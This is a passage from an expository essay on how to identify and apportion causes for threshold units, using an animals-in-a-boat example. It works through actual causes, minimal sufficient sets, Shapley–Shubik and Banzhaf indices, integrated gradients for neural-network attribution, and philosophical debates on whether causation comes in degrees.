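In the weak boat, all five animals are aboard and the boat sinks, so any group of them meets the first condition. If only the cow stays ashore, the load is 10 and the boat still sinks, so the cow fails the second condition. The cow and the sheep together pass it, because without them the load is 8 and the boat floats. Neither passes alone, so the pair meets the third condition and is an actual cause, of which the cow is only a part. Testing the other groups in the same way gives the list of minimal blocking sets.

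The clause about holding other variables fixed has no effect here, because the animals board independently. It matters when changing one variable would change another. Suppose a goat weighing 1 is waiting on the jetty beside the tight boat and will jump in only if the mouse does not. Without the mouse, the goat boards and the boat still sinks. But in fact the goat stayed ashore. If we hold it there and remove the mouse, the load is 14 and the boat floats. The mouse is therefore an actual cause, even though it fails the ordinary but-for test.

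Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, use both kinds of set to explain why a simulated self-driving car crashed. A sufficient explanation, in their terms, is a minimal group of obstacles that would reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. An actual cause is a minimal group whose removal would have prevented the crash with every other obstacle in place. An engineer can use a sufficient set to reproduce a fault in the simplest possible test, and a blocking set to decide what to clear from the track.

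The choice between these definitions can change what counts as a cause. In the tight boat, the only minimal sufficient set contains all five animals, while each animal is a blocking set by itself. Halpern's 2015 definition therefore counts each animal as a separate cause, while the other approach counts all five together as one cause. The results are reversed for a unit that has two active inputs and needs only one of them. Each input is sufficient alone, but preventing the output would mean removing both, so the 2015 definition counts the pair as the cause, whereas Halpern and Pearl's earlier account counts each input as a cause.

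### The theorem on threshold units

Albantakis and colleagues, who allow an event only one cause, proved that when any threshold unit with equally weighted inputs needs k active inputs to fire, and at least k are active, the cause of its firing is a set of exactly k active inputs. There is only one such set if exactly k inputs are active, but if more are active there are several, and the symmetry of the inputs leaves open which one is the cause.

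Their method scores each candidate set by how strongly the firing of the unit points back to it. They treat every combination of inputs as equally likely beforehand. Then they compare the probability that the whole set S was present, given that the unit fired, with the probability that it was present anyway. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as comparing the probability of firing with and without the information that S was present:

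score of S = log₂ [ P(fires, given S) / P(fires) ].

The fraction's numerator reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when S is sufficient, so all sufficient sets tie for the highest score. Albantakis and colleagues then discard any set that contains a smaller one with the same score, which leaves the minimal sufficient sets.

The same calculation works for the weak boat, although its passengers have different weights. Of the 32 possible combinations of passengers, 13 sink it. If the cow is aboard, the probability of sinking rises from 13/32 to 11/16, a score of about 0.76 bits. If the cow and the donkey are both aboard, it rises to 1, a score of about 1.30 bits. The other three minimal sufficient sets also score 1.30, even though each has an extra member, so the tie does not depend on the inputs being alike. Albantakis and colleagues also conclude that for any outcome with several sufficient sets,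 the cause remains undetermined among them.

They also ask what each input brought about. In a unit with equal weights, every group of up to k active inputs has the unit's firing as its effect. If four inputs are active and the unit needs three, each of the four has the firing as its effect, although the cause of the firing includes only three of them. This strange result follows from allowing only one cause. If we instead count every member of every minimal sufficient set as a cause, all four inputs are causes, as they are under Wright's test.

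### Finding the sets

For a single unit, we can easily find one smallest sufficient set by adding up the active inputs, heaviest first, until the load reaches the threshold. This greedy method works because no three inputs can weigh more than the three heaviest, and the same is true for any other number of inputs. In the weak boat, we add the cow and then the donkey, reach 9 and stop. We can find a smallest blocking set just as easily by removing inputs, heaviest first, until the weight removed exceeds the surplus.

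Another method is to start with all the inputs, go through them one at a time, and drop each one if those left are still sufficient. The result is always a minimal set but not always a smallest one, and it depends on the order. If we go through the weak boat's passengers in boarding order, we can drop the cow, which leaves 10. We then have to keep the donkey, the pig and the sheep, but can drop the mouse, so we end up with a sufficient set of three that leaves out the heaviest animal. If we start from the mouse and work backwards, we drop the mouse, the sheep and the pig, and end up with the cow and the donkey.

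Listing all the sets is harder. If 20 equal inputs are active and the threshold is 10, any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient set, and there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 from 20. With 40 inputs and a threshold of 20, there are about 138 billion. When the inputs are equal, we don't need the list, because "any 10 of the 20" describes it completely. When the weights are unequal, the only short description may be the weights and the threshold themselves.

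Finding even one sufficient set in a network takes work, because an input affects the output through many units and has no single weight. Kar and colleagues used the discarding method on their small networks for recognising handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. Each network had one hidden layer of 8 to 128 units. They translated each network into logical constraints, then went through the pixels one at a time. At each step, an automated reasoning program checked whether the remaining pixels guaranteed the same output whatever values the others took.

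For networks that distinguished only the digits 1, 5 and 9, the minimal sets averaged between 98 and 214 pixels, or 12.5% to 27% of the image. For networks that handled all ten digits, the sets averaged between 280 and 437 pixels, or 36% to 56%. With the first encoding, a search took between 6 and 11 hours on average for the three-digit networks. A better encoding reduced this to between 3 and 8 minutes.

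Minimal sets leave out irrelevant pixels, whereas on average 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer. This share fell to 37% when SHAP used a million samples, and it depends partly on the score at which the researchers counted a pixel as relevant. But a set of 437 pixels is more than half the image, which is large for an explanation, and the method finds only one set when there may be a very large number.

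Strobel and colleagues looked for all the minimal causes under Halpern's definition in networks whose inputs depended on one another. In one example, a network scores the risk that a loan applicant will default and classifies scores of 0.5 or more as high risk. An applicant with high expenses and negative cashflow scores 0.66. Changing the high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so they are a cause. Changing only the negative cashflow does not make the applicant low risk, because in the researchers' model this also changes whether the applicant has unsecured debts. If the unsecured debts are held at their actual value, changing the cashflow does make the applicant low risk, so negative cashflow is also a cause. The only minimal sufficient set contains both features.

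For the main experiment, they generated random systems of 6 to 34 yes-or-no variables and trained a network on each. They counted the outcome as changed if the network's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by more than 0.3. Their algorithm rules out whole groups of possibilities at once, and finished every run with up to 28 variables within the three-minute limit. Checking every possibility separately was too slow with 22 or more variables.

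Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one, and 18.3% had none because no combination of changes moved the output far enough. These percentages come from artificial systems and would change with a different cut-off. However, a more realistic test also found multiple causes. It used a network trained on US government data to flag households on food assistance for a benefits check. The median flagged household had 23 minimal causes. When the researchers ignored the dependencies between inputs, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the causes they found were spurious.

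### Absent inputs as causes

So far every cause has been something present, but when some inputs are inhibitory, an absence can also be a cause. Suppose the weak boat has fittings for the float that takes 2 off the load, but nobody has attached it. The cow and the donkey together weigh 9, which sinks the boat only because the float is missing. They are therefore sufficient only in combination with the absence of the float.

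A small change to the formula makes this exact. Let x be 1 if the float is attached and 0 if it is not. Its contribution to the load is −2x, which we can rewrite as

−2x = −2 + 2(1 − x).

The term 1 − x is 1 when the float is absent. Moving the constant −2 to the other side of the inequality raises the threshold from 9 to 11, and the absence of the float then counts as an extra passenger weighing 2. All the weights are now positive, so the methods above apply. The boat has seven minimal sufficient sets, and four of them include the absence of the float. The other three, one of which is the set of cow, donkey and sheep, are heavy enough to sink the boat with or without the float.

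Albantakis and colleagues use the same relabelling in a story about a king whose bodyguard puts an antidote in his tea while an assassin adds poison. The king survives if there is an antidote or no poison. Since there was poison, only the antidote counts as the cause of his survival. They also apply their theorem to units that don't fire. If a unit has four equal inputs and needs three to fire, the absence of any two is enough to prevent it from firing.

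The minimal sets that Kar and colleagues found in the digit networks also include absences. They contain blank pixels as well as inked ones, even in networks with no negative weights, because the researchers were explaining the whole output, including why the units for the other digits did not fire. Ink in the wrong place could have made one of those units fire, so the set has to include some blank pixels.

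If the missing float is a cause, the rule by itself does not exclude every other thing that might have held the boat up, such as a balloon. The list of inputs we start with excludes them. An artificial network's design fixes that list. For a boat, someone has to decide what belongs on it, and it seems reasonable to include a float that has its own fittings and leave out the balloon.

### Too many causes?

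People who feel that four sufficient sets and five blocking sets don't answer the question of who sank the weak boat can list the individual causes instead, because the sets together include every animal involved. Most philosophers already accept that an event has many causes, as a forest fire has both lightning and oxygen.

There is no fact about whether the sufficient sets or the blocking sets are *the* cause, which is harder to accept. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) argues that several objective relations link causes to effects, and that different ones matter in different situations. He calls the search for the one true causal relation, which philosophers have assumed exists, "a wild goose chase". Sufficient sets and blocking sets fit Hitchcock's account well. Both are facts about the boat, and each can be worked out from the other, so settling a dispute about the word "cause"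 would not tell us anything more about it.

Having many sets is sometimes useful. Strobel and colleagues point out that a single cause may mislead someone auditing a decision, since there could be other, independent reasons for the same result. An applicant who hears only about their income would not learn that their expenses mattered too. But most applicants probably wouldn't want to read 23 causes.

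The more serious objection is that the view treats the cow and the mouse alike. Wright's test counts both as causes of the weak boat's sinking, and nothing in it makes the cow more of a cause. A defender can reply that the test was only meant to identify who was involved. A teaspoon of water and a river can both be causes of a flood without being equally important, just as two people can both be taxpayers but pay very different amounts.

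Counting the minimal sufficient sets that each animal belongs to can rank a lighter animal above a heavier one. For the weak boat, the mouse is in only one set and the cow is in three, which seems about right. But the pig is also in three, while the donkey, which is heavier, is in two. The donkey and the cow are enough to sink the boat together, so no minimal set can contain both of them and another animal. The cow and the pig need a third animal, which can be either the sheep or the mouse, so that pair appears in two sets. The pig therefore gets a higher count than the donkey, even though replacing the pig with the donkey in any group would only make the boat more likely to sink.

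## A share for each input

Crediting the pivot makes the answer depend on the boarding order, and counting minimal sufficient sets ranks the pig above the donkey. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a measure that avoids both problems. They measured a committee member's power as the chance that the member is the pivot when everyone votes in a random order. To apply this to the boat, we find the pivot in every possible boarding order and give each passenger a share equal to the fraction of orders in which it is the pivot.

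### Averaging over every boarding order

The formula sorts the orders by who is already aboard when a passenger arrives. Let v(S) be 1 if the group S is heavy enough to sink the boat, and 0 otherwise. With n passengers, the share of passenger i is the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of

[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the fraction of all boarding orders in which exactly the members of S board before i. The second bracket is 1 if the boat floats with S aboard but sinks when i joins, and 0 otherwise. *International university rankings*, a survey of ways to combine several measures into one score, describes the result as the probability that a voter is pivotal in a random ordering.

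In the weak boat, the mouse is the pivot only if the load is exactly 8 when it boards, and the cow and the pig are the only group that weighs 8. Those two can board in two orders, and the donkey and the sheep can board after the mouse in two orders, so the mouse is the pivot in 4 of the 120 orders. For each passenger, the table gives the number of groups that the passenger would tip over the threshold.

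| Passenger | Groups of one (6 orders each) | Groups of two (4 orders each) | Groups of three (6 orders each) | All groups | Orders as pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 44 |
| Donkey | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Pig | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Sheep | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Mouse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The cow's share is therefore 44/120, or about 37%, and the mouse's is about 3%. In the tight boat, the last animal to board is always the pivot, so each animal gets one fifth.

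An input's share can therefore be far from proportional to its weight. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (2023) uses the index to study shareholders, and includes a company whose three owners hold 10%, 45% and 45%. If decisions need a majority, any two owners together have one, so each owner is the pivot in a third of the orders.

Shapley and Shubik applied their index to the UN Security Council, which then had 11 members. A resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. This rule is a threshold unit in which each permanent member has a weight of 5, each temporary member has a weight of 1, and θ is 27. A temporary member is the pivot only if it votes seventh, after all five permanent members and one other temporary member. For each temporary member, that happens in one order in 462, so the six together have 1/77 of the power.

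### Counting groups instead of orders

The "all groups" column of the table shows a measure that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed again in 1965. It treats every group of other passengers as equally likely and ignores the order in which they boarded. Of the 16 groups that the other four animals can form, the cow would sink 9 that would otherwise float, and the mouse would sink only 1. If each of the other animals tossed a coin to decide whether to board, the cow would have a 9 in 16 chance of making the difference between floating and sinking.

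These chances do not add up to 1. They total 25/16 in the weak boat and 5/16 in the tight boat, where each animal tips the boat only when all the others are aboard. To get shares, we divide each animal's count by the sum of the counts. The shares are 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25 in the weak boat, and 1/5 each in the tight boat.

Braham and van Hees (2009) adopt this measure in *Degrees of Causation* to add degrees to Wright's test. They count the sufficient groups to which an action was necessary, including groups that contain other members they do not need.

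They also considered counting only minimal sufficient sets, but rejected this because of an example with a committee of five. A motion passes if the first member votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. Suppose all five vote in favour. The first member belongs to only one minimal sufficient set, which has no other members, while each of the others belongs to three. Counting minimal sets would give the first member 1/13 of the credit and each of the others 3/13, although the first member can pass the motion alone. The broader count gives the first member 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

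### Distance from the but-for test

Another measure starts from the but-for test. In Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, an input's *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that input. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. If no set of changes would do, the input is not a cause and its degree is 0.

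The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree would be 1/501.

In the tight boat, every animal has a degree of 1. In the weak boat, removing the sheep from the full load of five animals leaves a weight of 13, and the boat then sinks only if the cow is aboard, so the cow's degree is 1/2. The donkey, the pig and the sheep also need only one removal, so they have the same degree. The mouse matters only when the other animals weigh exactly 8. This requires removing both the donkey and the sheep, so the mouse's degree is 1/3. The list of minimal blocking sets gives the same answers, because an animal's degree is 1 divided by the size of the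 smallest such set that includes it.

These numbers are not shares, because they add up to 5 in the tight boat and 2⅓ in the weak one, not to 1. Each number also depends only on the easiest way of making that animal decisive, so the cow and the sheep tie in the weak boat even though the cow would be decisive in three times as many groups.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

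### Why the gradient is zero

An image can have thousands of pixels, too many to try every group. Researchers who study artificial networks often start instead with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. This doesn't help with a threshold unit, because the output is 0 at every load below θ and 1 at every load above it. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at θ, where the output jumps and has no gradient. With a load of 15 in the weak boat, for example, the boat would still sink if the cow lost a little weight.

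Smoothing the step does not help much. Suppose the output is the S-shaped curve sigmoid(k × (load − 9)). Its slope with respect to the load is k × s × (1 − s), where s is the output. With k = 1 and a load of 15, the output is 0.9975 and the slope is only 0.0025. Multiplying the slope by each animal's weight and adding these up gives 0.037, so the gradient accounts for less than 4% of the output. With k = 5, it accounts for less than a ten-billionth. Engineers have the same problem training networks of all-or-nothing units, because a small change to a weight usually doesn't change the output. To get around this, they commonly use the slope of a smoother curve during training.

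The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes the problem in an image-recognition network called Inception. For one picture, the network gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient and adding the results gave about 0.00005, and some of the highest-scoring pixels were under a bridge that had nothing to do with the boat. When the researchers darkened the picture and gradually restored it, the network's output rose steeply at first and flattened once the picture reached a fifth of its full brightness, so the gradient at full brightness reflected only the flat part.

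### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who wrote that account, proposed a remedy called *integrated gradients* in 2017. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. It averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by how much the input changed. Because the path includes the steep part of the curve, the average includes the gradients there.

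With an empty boat as the baseline, the method has a simple result for a threshold unit. Let the load be L = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let the output be g(L), where g is any smooth function. Scale all the passengers up together by a factor α that runs from 0 to 1, so that the load at each point is αL. By the chain rule, the gradient for input i at that point is wᵢ × g′(αL). The attribution of input i is therefore

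xᵢ × ∫₀¹ wᵢ g′(αL) dα = (wᵢxᵢ / L) × [ g(L) − g(0) ].

The integral is the same for every input because g′ depends only on the total load. The last bracket is the whole change in output, and wᵢxᵢ / L is input i's share of the load, so each input's share of the change equals its share of the load. The threshold is part of g, so it affects the size of the change but not each input's share of it.

A step is not smooth, but a steep sigmoid can approximate it as closely as we like, and the shares are the same at every steepness. For the tight boat, we can centre the curve at 14.5, because a sigmoid is only halfway up at its midpoint and no group of whole animals weighs between 14 and 15. For both boats, the shares are then 5/15 for the cow, 4/15 for the donkey, 3/15 for the pig, 2/15 for the sheep and 1/15 for the mouse.

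We can picture this as all five animals getting into the boat gradually and together. Every small addition to the load is 5 parts cow, 4 parts donkey, 3 parts pig, 2 parts sheep and 1 part mouse. That includes the addition that crosses the threshold, so the pivot is a mixture of all five wherever the threshold is. If the float that takes 2 off the load is also attached to the weak boat, the load is 13 and the boat still sinks. The cow's share becomes 5/13, and the float's share is −2/13.

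Braham and van Hees reach the same numbers with a different method. In one of their examples, a firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin in a river and another dumps half a litre, when 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. They treat each half litre as a separate action, which makes five identical actions, and then add up each firm's share. The first firm gets 4/5 and the second gets 1/5. If we divide the animals into 15 units of weight 1, each unit gets 1/15 by symmetry, so the cow's five units get 5/15, whichever boat it is in.

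The result is exact only when the output depends on a single weighted sum. In a network with many layers, an input's effect can vary along the path, so its attribution has to be computed. The code in the blog post computes it in 50 steps between the black image and the real one.

### Why the measures disagree

This table gives the results for both boats, with the animals in order of weight.

| Measure | Boat | Cow | Donkey | Pig | Sheep | Mouse |
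|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | weak | 36.7% | 28.3% | 20% | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| Shapley–Shubik | tight | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Banzhaf, as shares | weak | 36% | 28% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Banzhaf, as shares | tight | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Degree of responsibility | weak | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Degree of responsibility | tight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | weak | 33.3% | 26.7% | 20% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
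| Integrated gradients | tight | 33.3% | 26.7% | 20% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Shapley–Shubik averages over random orders, in which a passenger is equally likely to find zero, one, two, three or four others aboard, while Banzhaf averages over coin tosses, which make two others the most likely number. This difference has a small effect in the weak boat but a larger one in the committee where one member can pass a motion alone. That member is the pivot whenever they vote first, second or third, so their Shapley–Shubik share is 60%, compared with 48% for Banzhaf.

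The two also satisfy different axioms. Shapley had proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a total meets four conditions:

1. The shares add up to the total.
2. Inputs that play interchangeable roles get equal shares.
3. An input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
4. If two problems are added together, each input's shares add together too.

The fourth condition, additivity, requires an input's share in a combined problem to equal the sum of its shares in the separate problems. Suppose a bet pays £1 if the five animals would sink the weak boat and another £1 if they would sink the tight one. Banzhaf shares give the cow 36p of the first pound and 20p of the second, for a total of 56p. If we treat the bet as one problem and add the counts before dividing, the cow gets 10/30 of £2, or 67p. The Shapley–Shubik method gives the cow about 57p either way.

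Braham and van Hees see no reason to accept additivity for the causes of a single event. They argue that combining two situations creates a new causal structure, and that contributions in the new structure need not depend only on contributions in the old ones. This is a fair reason not to treat Shapley's theorem as decisive, but it is no reason to prefer Banzhaf. Additivity also seems harmless in the bet, where neither boat affects the other.

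Integrated gradients also satisfies versions of all four conditions, so the conditions alone do not explain why it gives the cow more than the mouse in the tight boat. It does so because it takes fractions of an animal into account. If each animal can only be aboard or ashore, the tight boat floats when any one of them is missing, so the cow and the mouse are interchangeable and the second condition requires equal shares. They are not interchangeable once fractions count, because removing half the cow takes 2.5 off the load and removing half the mouse takes off only 0.5.

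The difference is clearest for the boat that sinks at 14. The mouse was not a cause there under Wright's test, and every measure based on whole animals gives it a share of zero, but integrated gradients still gives it 1/15.

If each animal is either aboard or not, the tight boat also behaves like one that sinks at 5 and carries five passengers of weight 1. Integrated gradients would give each of those passengers a fifth, so the proportional answer makes sense only where the weights mean something apart from the threshold rule. A cow's weight can be measured on a scale, but the weights in the Security Council example are just one way to write the voting rule, and a weight of 7 for each permanent member with a threshold of 37 would describe the same rule.

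Proportional shares seem right for water, toxins and pixel brightness, which can vary by degrees. Votes and passengers are either present or absent, so a measure that relies on fractions of them, such as half a vote, needs further justification.

### Computing the shares

For a single threshold unit, the proportional shares take one addition and one division each. The other measures can be much harder to compute. An input of weight 1 has a Shapley–Shubik share above zero only if some group of the other inputs weighs exactly θ − 1. Checking whether such a group exists is the subset-sum problem, and no known method is fast for every list of large numbers. The same difficulty applies to the Banzhaf count and the degree of responsibility, because they are zero in exactly the same cases.

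An exact share is even harder to compute, because it requires counting all such groups instead of finding one. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing it for a weighted vote is *#P-complete*. This means a fast method would also give fast methods for a large class of counting problems, including counting the solutions of any logical formula.

The difficulty comes from large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, a method called dynamic programming avoids listing the groups:

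1. Make a table with an entry for each group size s and each load below θ. Each entry will hold the number of groups of the other inputs with that size and load.
2. Start with a single group, the empty one.
3. Bring in the other inputs one at a time. For an input of weight w, add to each entry the number of earlier groups that were one member smaller and w lighter.
4. Find the entries whose load is below θ but would reach it with the input we are interested in. Multiply each by s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! and add them up.

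For the mouse in the weak boat, the last step finds one group of two with a load of 8, which gives 1 × 2! × 2! / 5!, or 4/120. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 1,000, the method takes about 10 million additions for each input, instead of checking all 2⁹⁹ possible groups. The Banzhaf count takes about 100,000 additions because it does not need the group sizes. The weights in trained networks are seldom small whole numbers. Rounding them makes the method usable but can change the result when a group's load is close to the threshold.

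Sampling works for any weights. We draw boarding orders at random, find the pivot in each, and record how often each input is the pivot. About 18,500 orders are enough to estimate an input's share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of inputs. That margin is too wide for small shares, such as that of a temporary member of the Security Council, which is about 0.2%.

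Exact shares are generally impractical to compute for whole networks. SHAP, the scoring method that Kar and colleagues compared with minimal sets of pixels, estimates Shapley-style shares. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives fast exact methods for computing several versions of these shares in some simpler models, but proves that computing the same versions is intractable for a wide range of neural networks.

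### Does causation come in degrees?

All these numbers are facts about the boat, but philosophers disagree about whether any of them measures how much of a cause a passenger was. Braham and van Hees think that being a cause is all or nothing, but that an action's overall contribution can be larger or smaller. They measure that contribution by counting the groups that needed the action. In one of their examples, a motion needs 51 votes to pass, and only two members, with 35 and 20 votes, support it. They say neither member is more of a cause than the other, because the motion needed both.

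Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, takes the opposite view of a very similar case. Suzy has seven gallons of water, Timmy has three, and nobody else has any. Together they fill a tank that needs ten gallons, so this is the tight boat with two passengers. Both contributions were necessary, yet Demirtas thinks it appropriate to call Suzy more of a cause. So even people who accept degrees of causation disagree about the tight boat. The examples do differ in that Suzy could have poured in only six gallons, while a member with 35 votes usually has to cast them all the same way.

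Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, distinguish causing an outcome from contributing to its causing. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote the novel *Good Omens* together. It makes no sense to say that one authored it more than the other, but one could have contributed more to the writing. Beebee and Kaiserman argue that the members of a minimal sufficient set likewise cause an outcome together, but can contribute to that causing to different degrees. They measure an input's contribution as the probability of the outcome given that input and the background conditions, divided by the sum of these probabilities for every member of the set.

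If each animal again boards on a coin toss, the weak boat sinks with probability 11/16 when the cow is aboard and 10/16 when the donkey is. In the set of cow and donkey, the cow contributes 11/21 and the donkey 10/21. In the set of cow, pig and mouse, the shares are 11/27, 9/27 and 7/27. The cow therefore has a separate degree for each set it belongs to, and no overall share. The tight boat has only one set, in which each animal contributes a fifth.

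The results depend heavily on the background probabilities. Beebee and Kaiserman asked whether civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be legitimate targets. They concluded that degrees of contribution draw no neat line between civilians and soldiers, because driving munitions to the front might be a large contribution in one situation and a small one in another. Kaiserman had already applied degrees of contribution to civil law in *Partial Liability* (2017), which argues that defendants should pay for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it.

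The best-known argument against degrees of causation is in *More of a Cause?* (Sartorio, 2020), which regards their appearance as an illusion. A contribution can be measured by how close it comes to being sufficient or by how close it comes to being necessary. These measures are equally plausible, and they can conflict. *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* gives the example of a dish made with a lot of black beans, which any other beans could have replaced, and a little cilantro, which nothing could have replaced. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more overall.

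Demirtas replies that conflicting measures of a thing are no reason to deny that it exists. Utilitarians and followers of Kant disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone concludes that moral rightness is an illusion. Goh (2023) also argues, in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, that Sartorio has not done enough to show that the appearance is misleading.

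Sartorio's conflict cannot arise between two passengers in the same boat. Replacing a lighter passenger with a heavier one never makes a group less likely to sink the boat, so the heavier passenger is always at least as close to being sufficient and to being necessary. For the same reason, a threshold unit with positive weights cannot combine a small irreplaceable ingredient with a large replaceable one. All four measures in the table rank the animals by weight, apart from ties. They differ in how much more they attribute to the cow than to the mouse, and at least one attributes the same amount to both.

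The conflict does arise when we compare animals in different boats. The mouse in the tight boat was necessary for the sinking but nowhere near sufficient, while an elephant that boards the weak boat with the other five animals is sufficient but not necessary. Asking which was more of a cause of its own boat's sinking raises the same puzzle as the beans and the cilantro.

Beebee has since changed her mind. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody needs degrees of causation. If one person's dumping caused more pollution than another's, we can base their punishments on the amount of pollution. That would work for the boat that takes on a bucket of water for every unit of load above 9, but not for a boat that simply sinks, because there is no amount to divide. For cases without amounts, Baron and colleagues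 recommend "cutting out the middleman". Anyone who says that the cow was more of a cause must have a reason, such as its being closer to necessary, and we can use that reason directly instead of a degree of causation.

They also argue that no overall degree could exist. Suppose one author of a paper had the idea for it, another spent the most hours on it and a third wrote most of the words. To say who contributed most overall, we would have to combine these rankings into one. Baron and colleagues appeal to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that no method of combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that no single ranking always decides the result.

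This argument is weaker for a single threshold unit than in the paper, because rankings by necessity and by sufficiency never conflict for such a unit. It regains its strength if time also counts. Baron and colleagues note that the legal philosopher Michael Moore links degrees of causation to closeness in time. That ranking puts the mouse first and the cow last in the tight boat.

In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) accept that there is no single correct measure but argue that degrees are still useful. Scientists usually have too many causes to deal with, and a bare list would not tell anyone where to start. A British government map of the causes of obesity, for example, has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped needs to know whether exercise, insulin or breakfast contributed most. Illari and her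 colleagues also point out that nutritionists agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease, even though they disagree about how to score a diet.

The two sides are closer than they appear. If several measures are useful for different purposes, as Illari and colleagues believe, then people who give a degree must also say which measure they used, which is most of what Baron and colleagues ask for. A harbourmaster who wants to divide the cost of raising the weak boat needs shares that add up to the whole bill, and so can't use degrees of responsibility. A harbourmaster who can turn away only one animal, and doesn't know which of the others will board, should use the Banzhaf count and turn away the cow.

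## The total or the threshold as the cause

A harbourmaster can divide the bill for raising a sunken boat in any proportions, but that doesn't mean the sinking itself can be divided among its causes. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, we cannot assign an amount of the effect to each. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. He thought it even more absurd to divide a man's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

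Some questions about which cause contributed more have answers. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober begins with whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can calculate the gravitational force from Newton's law and the electrical force from Coulomb's law, each without knowing the other, and the two add up to the total force.

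### Weight adds up and sinking does not

A boat's load is like the forces on a particle, but its sinking is like the wall. For example, suppose only the cow and the donkey ever use the weak boat, which sinks when its load reaches 9.

| Aboard | Load | Sinks (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| cow | 5 | 0 |
| donkey | 4 | 0 |
| cow and donkey | 9 | 1 |

The cow adds 5 to the load whether or not the donkey is aboard. It adds 0 to the last column without the donkey and 1 with it. To measure the interaction, we take the result with both animals, subtract the result with each one alone, and add back the result with neither. For the load this gives 9 − 5 − 4 + 0 = 0, so there is no interaction. For the sinking it gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the interaction is the whole effect. The cow supplied 5/9 of the load, but we need a further rule to conclude that it supplied 5/9 of the sinking.

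Scientists often avoid this difficulty by dividing up the variation across many cases instead of the effect in one case. Lewontin's main target was this method, the analysis of variance. Suppose the cow boards on a fraction p of trips and the donkey, independently, on a fraction q. The cow's share of the variation in sinking is then

q(1 − p) / (1 − pq).

If the cow boards on half the trips and the donkey on nine in ten, the cow accounts for 82% of the variation, the donkey for 9%, and their interaction for the other 9%. If the animals swap boarding rates, the donkey accounts for 82%, even though the boat and the animals' weights are the same.

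If the cow boards on every trip, its share is zero and the donkey's is 100%, even though leaving the cow ashore would prevent every sinking. Lewontin made the same point about heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1.0, a simple change in the environment might alter it completely. Otherwise, he noted, nobody could treat inborn disorders of metabolism.

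Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the *norm of reaction* instead, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. His example from real data was the survival of fruit-fly larvae of different genetic types at three temperatures. On a graph with one line for each type, many of the lines crossed, so which type did better depended on the temperature. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, compares Lewontin with Neven Sesardic, a philosopher who opposed him in the dispute, and suggests that they disagree partly because they have different concepts of genetic causation.

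### Dividing an interaction by axiom

People who define shares by axioms can answer Lewontin. Shapley's four conditions allow exactly one way to divide a total, and none of them requires the effects of the inputs to add up, since the additivity condition applies to separate problems rather than separate inputs. When only the cow and the donkey use the weak boat, each gets half the credit for sinking it. Likewise, if a wall needs both bricks and mortar, the bricklayer and the man who mixes the mortar each get half the credit.

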